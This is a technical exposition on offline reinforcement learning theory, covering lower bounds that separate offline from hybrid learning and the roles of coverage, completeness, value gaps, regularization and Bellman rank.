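For smaller values of ε, the proof adds a random step before the first choice. With probability 4ε the episode enters the hard problem, and otherwise it gives no reward. To get within ε overall, the learner must still solve the hard problem to within 1/4, but only a fraction 4ε of the records come from it. At ε = 0.01, that is one record in 25, and the bound is on the order of 100,000 records.

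Confusing u and v leads to a loss of 1.01, because the learner knows how to act at the end of only one of the two routes. In a bandit, the same confusion would lose only 0.01, the difference between the two arms, so a learner that tolerates a loss of 0.05 could ignore it.

### Complete trajectories

An online learner can settle the question in one episode by taking u and seeing whether u leads to Safe or Risky. With the lottery at ε = 0.01, the learner waits an average of 25 episodes for the chance to do this.

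A recorded trajectory would give the same answer, since it would show both the first action and the final state. So the simple version is hard only because its records are separate transitions. Liu and colleagues remove this limitation with the fresh draws that Jia and colleagues had used for policy evaluation. They replace the middle step with a series of steps, each with two actions. One keeps the process in its group without a penalty, and the other subtracts 2 from the reward and leads to a random state from either group.

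The policy that collected the data takes the costly action half the time, so only one trajectory in 2^(H−4) preserves the connection between the first action and the final state. With H = 24, that is about one in a million, yet C\* is at most 4.

In this version, an offline learner needs at least on the order of

(1/ε) × min(2^H, √S, 1/Δ²)

trajectories, divided by a polynomial in H. An online learner still needs only one episode that enters the problem, because it can avoid the costly action every time. All four functions already rate that action lower, so it doesn't have to discover this by trial.

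### Pairing the lower bound with Hy-Q's guarantee

Combining this lower bound with the theorem for Hy-Q gives an information-theoretic separation between offline and hybrid learning. Hy-Q's conditions hold in both versions of the problem:

- The class is realizable and Bellman complete.
- The transfer coefficient of the best policy is at most 1. The only possible Bellman error on that policy's path is Δ at the first choice, and the error is just as large for both actions in the data.
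- The bilinear rank is at most four, because the matrix of average Bellman errors has one row and one column for each function.

None of these quantities depends on S or grows as Δ shrinks. In the three-step version, the total reward is at most 4 after shifting all rewards to be nonnegative. For ε = 0.25 and a failure probability of 5%, Hy-Q's formula gives a total of about 121,000 offline and online records, ignoring constants and further logarithmic factors.

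With a million states and Δ = 0.01, the offline bound is only of order 4,000, so the two theorems do not prove an advantage for Hy-Q at these values. If the states are images, there can easily be 10^16 of them. With that many states and Δ = 0.0001, the offline bound rises to 400 million, while Hy-Q's stays the same.

Hy-Q does much better on this problem than its bound suggests, and it doesn't need to find out which action leads to Safe. At worst, its first policy reaches Risky and plays the worse of x and y, for an expected loss of 3.01 when Δ = 0.01. After that one episode, the next regression identifies the better of the two. Hy-Q can then earn 1 in Risky as well as in Safe, so confusing u and v adds only 0.01 to its expected loss.

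Interaction would also work here without the dataset, because coverability is at most 6 and the class is complete, so GOLF's online guarantee applies. The problem therefore shows that a learner may need to explore even when its data cover the best policy, but not that it needs the data.

### How earlier guarantees avoid the problem

The negative answer applies to general function classes. The comparison with earlier results in the work of Liu and colleagues shows how narrow the remaining gap was:

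| The data cover | Assumptions about the function class | Is offline learning always possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Every policy | Contains Q\*, complete | Yes |
| Every policy | Contains every policy's Q-function, not complete | No |
| The optimal policy | Contains every policy's Q-function, complete for every policy | Yes |
| The optimal policy | Linear, contains Q\*, complete | Yes |
| The optimal policy | General, contains Q\*, complete | No |

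Golowich and Moitra proved the positive result for linear classes in 2024. The hard problem does not contradict it, because the class of four functions would no longer be complete if it also contained their averages, as a linear class must. Averaging the two last-step functions gives x and y a value of −0.5 in Risky, so the highest value there is 0, from z, while the highest value in Safe is still 1. One step of dynamic programming would then give 0 in group A and 1 in group B, so the class would have to distinguish the groups.

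Completeness for every policy fails for a similar reason. A policy that always plays z earns 1 from group B and 0 from group A, so any class containing its values would again have to reveal the groups.

Uehara and Sun proved in 2021 that coverage of the optimal policy is enough for offline learning if the learner also has a class of complete models of the environment. Here, however, that class would need a model for every way of dividing the middle states. With a million middle states, the logarithm of the number of models is about 693,000, which makes the guarantee useless at realistic sample sizes.

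In practice, an image often contains hints about what follows it, and a good representation could learn to use them. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but it shows that completeness alone doesn't provide those hints.

### Estimation error and decision complexity

Liu and colleagues divide offline learning into two tasks. The learner first uses the data to narrow the class to a confidence set, which contains the functions that fit them about as well as possible. It then chooses a policy without knowing which of these functions is Q\*.

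The estimation error belongs to the first task. It is the squared sum of a function's average Bellman errors along the optimal policy's path, maximized over the functions in the confidence set. With a complete class and n records, it is at most of order H³C\*/n, times a logarithmic factor. Coverage of the optimal policy is therefore enough to make this error small.

Decision complexity, which belongs to the second task, measures how much the learner may still lose in the worst environment consistent with the confidence set. In the hard problem with Δ = 0.01, all four functions have a total error of at most 0.01 along the best path. Yet if the data can't exclude any of them, no policy can guarantee an expected loss below 0.505. The learner then has an almost perfect estimate of Q\* along the best path but still doesn't know which actions to take.

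### Two forms of pessimism

The same confidence set can lead to different decisions, depending on what the learner is pessimistic about. Policy-centric pessimism finds each policy's lowest value across the environments in the confidence set, then chooses the policy for which this value is highest. Value-centric pessimism first chooses the environment whose best achievable value is lowest, then uses that environment's optimal policy.

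A bandit with two actions shows the difference. Suppose the data leave these two possibilities:

| | Value of x | Value of y | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second possibility | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Policy-centric pessimism chooses x, whose lowest value is 0.49, over y, whose lowest value is 0. Value-centric pessimism selects the second possibility because its best value is 0.51, compared with 1 under the first, so it plays y. The policy-centric choice is safer because x loses only 0.02 if the second possibility is true, while y loses 1 if the first is true.

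Earlier methods based on Q\* nevertheless used the value-centric form. Q\* gives the value of acting optimally, but it does not directly give the value of an arbitrary policy. A learner can compare the lowest values of different policies if it has models or a Q-function for every policy, but candidates for Q\* alone do not provide those values for most policies.

Liu and colleagues get around this by considering every environment whose optimal Q-function is in the confidence set. Write J_M(π) for the expected reward of policy π in environment M, and π_M for the best policy there. Their offline decision-estimation coefficient is

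min over ρ of [ max over M of (J_M(π_M) − J_M(ρ)) / E(M) ],

where ρ is a policy or a random mixture of policies. E(M) is the largest total average Bellman error, in absolute value, that any function in the confidence set has along the path of π_M in M. The coefficient therefore compares the possible loss in each environment with the amount by which the candidate functions disagree with that environment.

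Decision-estimation coefficients come from online learning, where they weigh a policy's possible loss against the information it would collect. An offline learner's policy collects no information, so the offline version measures disagreement along each environment's best path. If the data cover that path poorly, the candidates can have large errors there, so the environment counts for less in the maximum.

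The algorithm E2D.OR chooses the mixture that achieves the minimum. Its loss is at most the coefficient times the square root of the estimation error. In the hard problem, the coefficient is at least 0.505/0.01, or about 50, and it grows without limit as Δ shrinks, so no choice of policy can avoid the lower bound.

In easier problems, E2D.OR can do much better than value-centric pessimism. Suppose one of x and y gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, but we don't know which, while z always gives 0.99. E2D.OR plays z and loses 0.01. Value-centric pessimism has to pick one of the two possibilities, and it loses 1 if it picks the wrong one. However, E2D.OR has to consider every environment consistent with the data, which would be computationally infeasible in large problems.

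### A gap between the best and second-best actions

Chen and Jiang (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Value and Density-Ratio Realizability*, had already shown that a value gap can make offline learning possible. Like Zhan and colleagues, they replaced completeness with a second function class for the optimal policy's density ratio. Their algorithm, PABC, takes the following steps:

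1. Discard every candidate Q-function whose value gap is below a chosen threshold in any state.
2. Keep the remaining functions whose weighted average Bellman errors on the data are close to zero for all the weights in the second class.
3. Choose the function with the lowest value at the start, and output its greedy policy.

The last step is value-centric pessimism, which works here because a gap makes wrong actions rare when value errors are small. If the chosen function assigns the starting state at most its true optimal value, its Bellman errors along the optimal path limit the total amount by which it can prefer other actions to the optimal ones. Each choice that differs from the optimal one adds at least the size of the gap to that total.

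Suppose the total Bellman error is 0.001, the gap Δ is 0.1 and H = 10. Then, along the optimal path, the learned policy disagrees with the optimal one at most 0.01 times per episode on average. Each disagreement reduces the return by at most 10, so the loss is at most 0.1. In general, the loss is at most H/Δ times the total Bellman error.

The threshold in the first step is hard to choose. If it is higher than the gap of Q\*, PABC discards Q\* itself. If it is much lower, the chosen function may have a tiny gap, which weakens the guarantee. Chen and Jiang therefore assumed that the learner either knows the gap or can interact with the environment a little.

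They also proved that PABC can estimate the best achievable reward without any gap, even when it can't find a policy that earns it. In the hard problem, all four functions assign the start a value of 1.51, so an offline learner knows the best policy's average reward but not which actions it takes. A few episodes are enough to check a candidate policy, since going to Safe and playing z earns 1.51 on average, while going to Risky and playing z earns 0.50.

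Another version of E2D.OR removes the need for these episodes. It subtracts a multiple of the squared error from the loss instead of dividing by the error, and its guarantee adapts to the true gap without knowing it. With a complete class and ignoring logarithms, the two versions have these bounds on the loss:

- with division, (H^2.5/Δ_f) × √(C\*/n), where Δ_f is the gap of the function with the lowest start value in the confidence set;
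- with subtraction, H^2.5 × (1/Δ² + C\*)/√n, where Δ is the gap of Q\*.

For H = 10, C\* = 2, ε = 0.1 and a gap of 0.1 in both cases, division requires about 2 billion records and subtraction about 104 billion. If Δ_f is 0.01, division requires 200 billion. Subtraction is therefore safer when the learner doesn't know the gap, but it can require far more records.

The lower bound shows that some dependence on 1/Δ² is unavoidable when there are enough states. The bound with division has the same dependence on the gap, but it grows with 1/ε², while the lower bound grows only with 1/ε.

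A gap also helps only if the data cover the optimal policy. Suppose u pays 0.6 on average and v pays 0.5, whichever of them leads to Safe. The gap is now 0.1, and the data still cover the policy that goes to Safe and plays z. If v leads to Safe, that policy earns 1.5, while the optimal policy earns 1.6 by going to Risky, where the data do not show which action to take. An offline learner can easily tell that u pays more than v, but it still doesn't know which leads to Safe, so it needs many records to reliably match the covered policy.

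In this setting, pessimism therefore loses its usual ability to compete with any well-covered policy, while Hy-Q retains it.

### Regularization and curved sets of actions

A learner with very many actions can rarely assume a gap, because some actions will be almost as good as the best. Regularization is another way to get a unique best policy. The learner maximizes reward minus α times the KL divergence from a reference policy, as in language model fine-tuning.

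The penalty makes the objective curved near its maximum, so a small deviation from the best policy lowers the objective by an amount proportional to the deviation's square. Liu and colleagues used this to derive a new inequality that bounds the loss by a divergence between the learned and optimal policies. The Bellman errors control this divergence directly, so the loss falls as 1/√n. The number of records needed therefore grows as 1/ε², and this is the first bound of that order for this setting.

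The bound becomes very large when the penalty is weak. With H = 10, lowering α from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the required number of records by nearly 10,000. The bound also applies to loss measured with the penalty included. For loss in reward alone, the rate is still 1/ε⁴, as in *Offline Minimax Soft-Q-learning Under Realizability and Partial Coverage*, although it no longer depends polynomially on the number of actions.

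Regularization does not solve the original hard problem, because it changes which assumptions hold. If the reference policy is uniform, the regularized optimal policy sometimes plays x and y, so the data no longer cover it. If the reference policy is the one that collected the data, the regularized optimal policy never plays x or y. Safe is then worth more than Risky, and the function class has to distinguish the two groups.

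The same analysis gives the first guarantee beyond the tabular setting for a form of Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) with a KL penalty. With its other settings chosen optimally, this form also needs on the order of 1/ε² records. The theorem assumes that the states in the data at each step follow from the recorded states and actions of the previous step, as they do when a policy collects whole episodes. The "optimal occupancy" data on which CQL failed in the combination lock violate this assumption, because random actions usually lead to the bad state, which the data leave out.

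A curved set of actions can have a similar effect without a penalty. Suppose each action is a point in a disc and its value increases in one direction, so the best action is a single point on the edge. There is no gap, because other points can be arbitrarily close to the best one in value. However, those points must also be close to it in position. If the set were a square, a whole side could be optimal, so equally good actions could be far apart.

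Liu and colleagues require the loss in value to be at least κ × distance^β, where distance is between the two actions' features. They also assume that Q\* is linear in the features and that actions with similar features have similar values under every policy. For a disc of radius 1 and a value that rises by 1 per unit of distance, κ = 1/2 and β = 2. If the estimation error falls like 1/n, their bound gives a sample size of order 1/ε^(2β), or 1/ε⁴ for the disc. The condition on the loss is useful when the linear class is not complete, since a complete linear class needs neither a gap nor curvature.

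### Low Bellman rank without completeness

Online learning can work without completeness if the environment has low Bellman rank, a condition like the low bilinear rank in Hy-Q's guarantee but with a vector X(π) for every policy π. Liu and colleagues proved that low Bellman rank does not help offline learners in the same way.

The proof turns the policy evaluation problem of Jia and colleagues into a choice at the start of an episode. One action gives a fixed reward, and the other enters the process, whose best policy is worth 1/30 more or 1/30 less than that reward. The class has only two functions, so the rank is small. C\* is of order H³, and the gap doesn't shrink as H grows. An offline learner still needs on the order of 2^H records to choose reliably, or about a billion when H = 30. An online learner can enter the process repeatedly and average the rewards.

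Offline learning is possible when there is a value gap and two further conditions hold. The first is policy feature coverage, which requires the vectors X(π) of the policies in the data to cover the vector of the optimal policy. Ordinary coverage of states and actions is not enough, because the low-rank structure relates averages over whole policies.

The second is double policy sampling, where the data contain pairs of independent records from the same policy. Suppose a function has an average error of +0.1 under one policy and −0.1 under another, and the dataset mixes their records equally. The overall average error is zero, so the function appears correct. But if the learner multiplies the errors from the two records in each pair, the average product is 0.01 for either policy, which reveals the mistake.

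With both conditions and a gap, the number of records required is on the order of 1/ε⁴. Liu and colleagues showed that neither condition is enough alone, even with a constant gap. The dataset therefore has to identify which records came from the same policy, and ordinary transition records do not contain that information.
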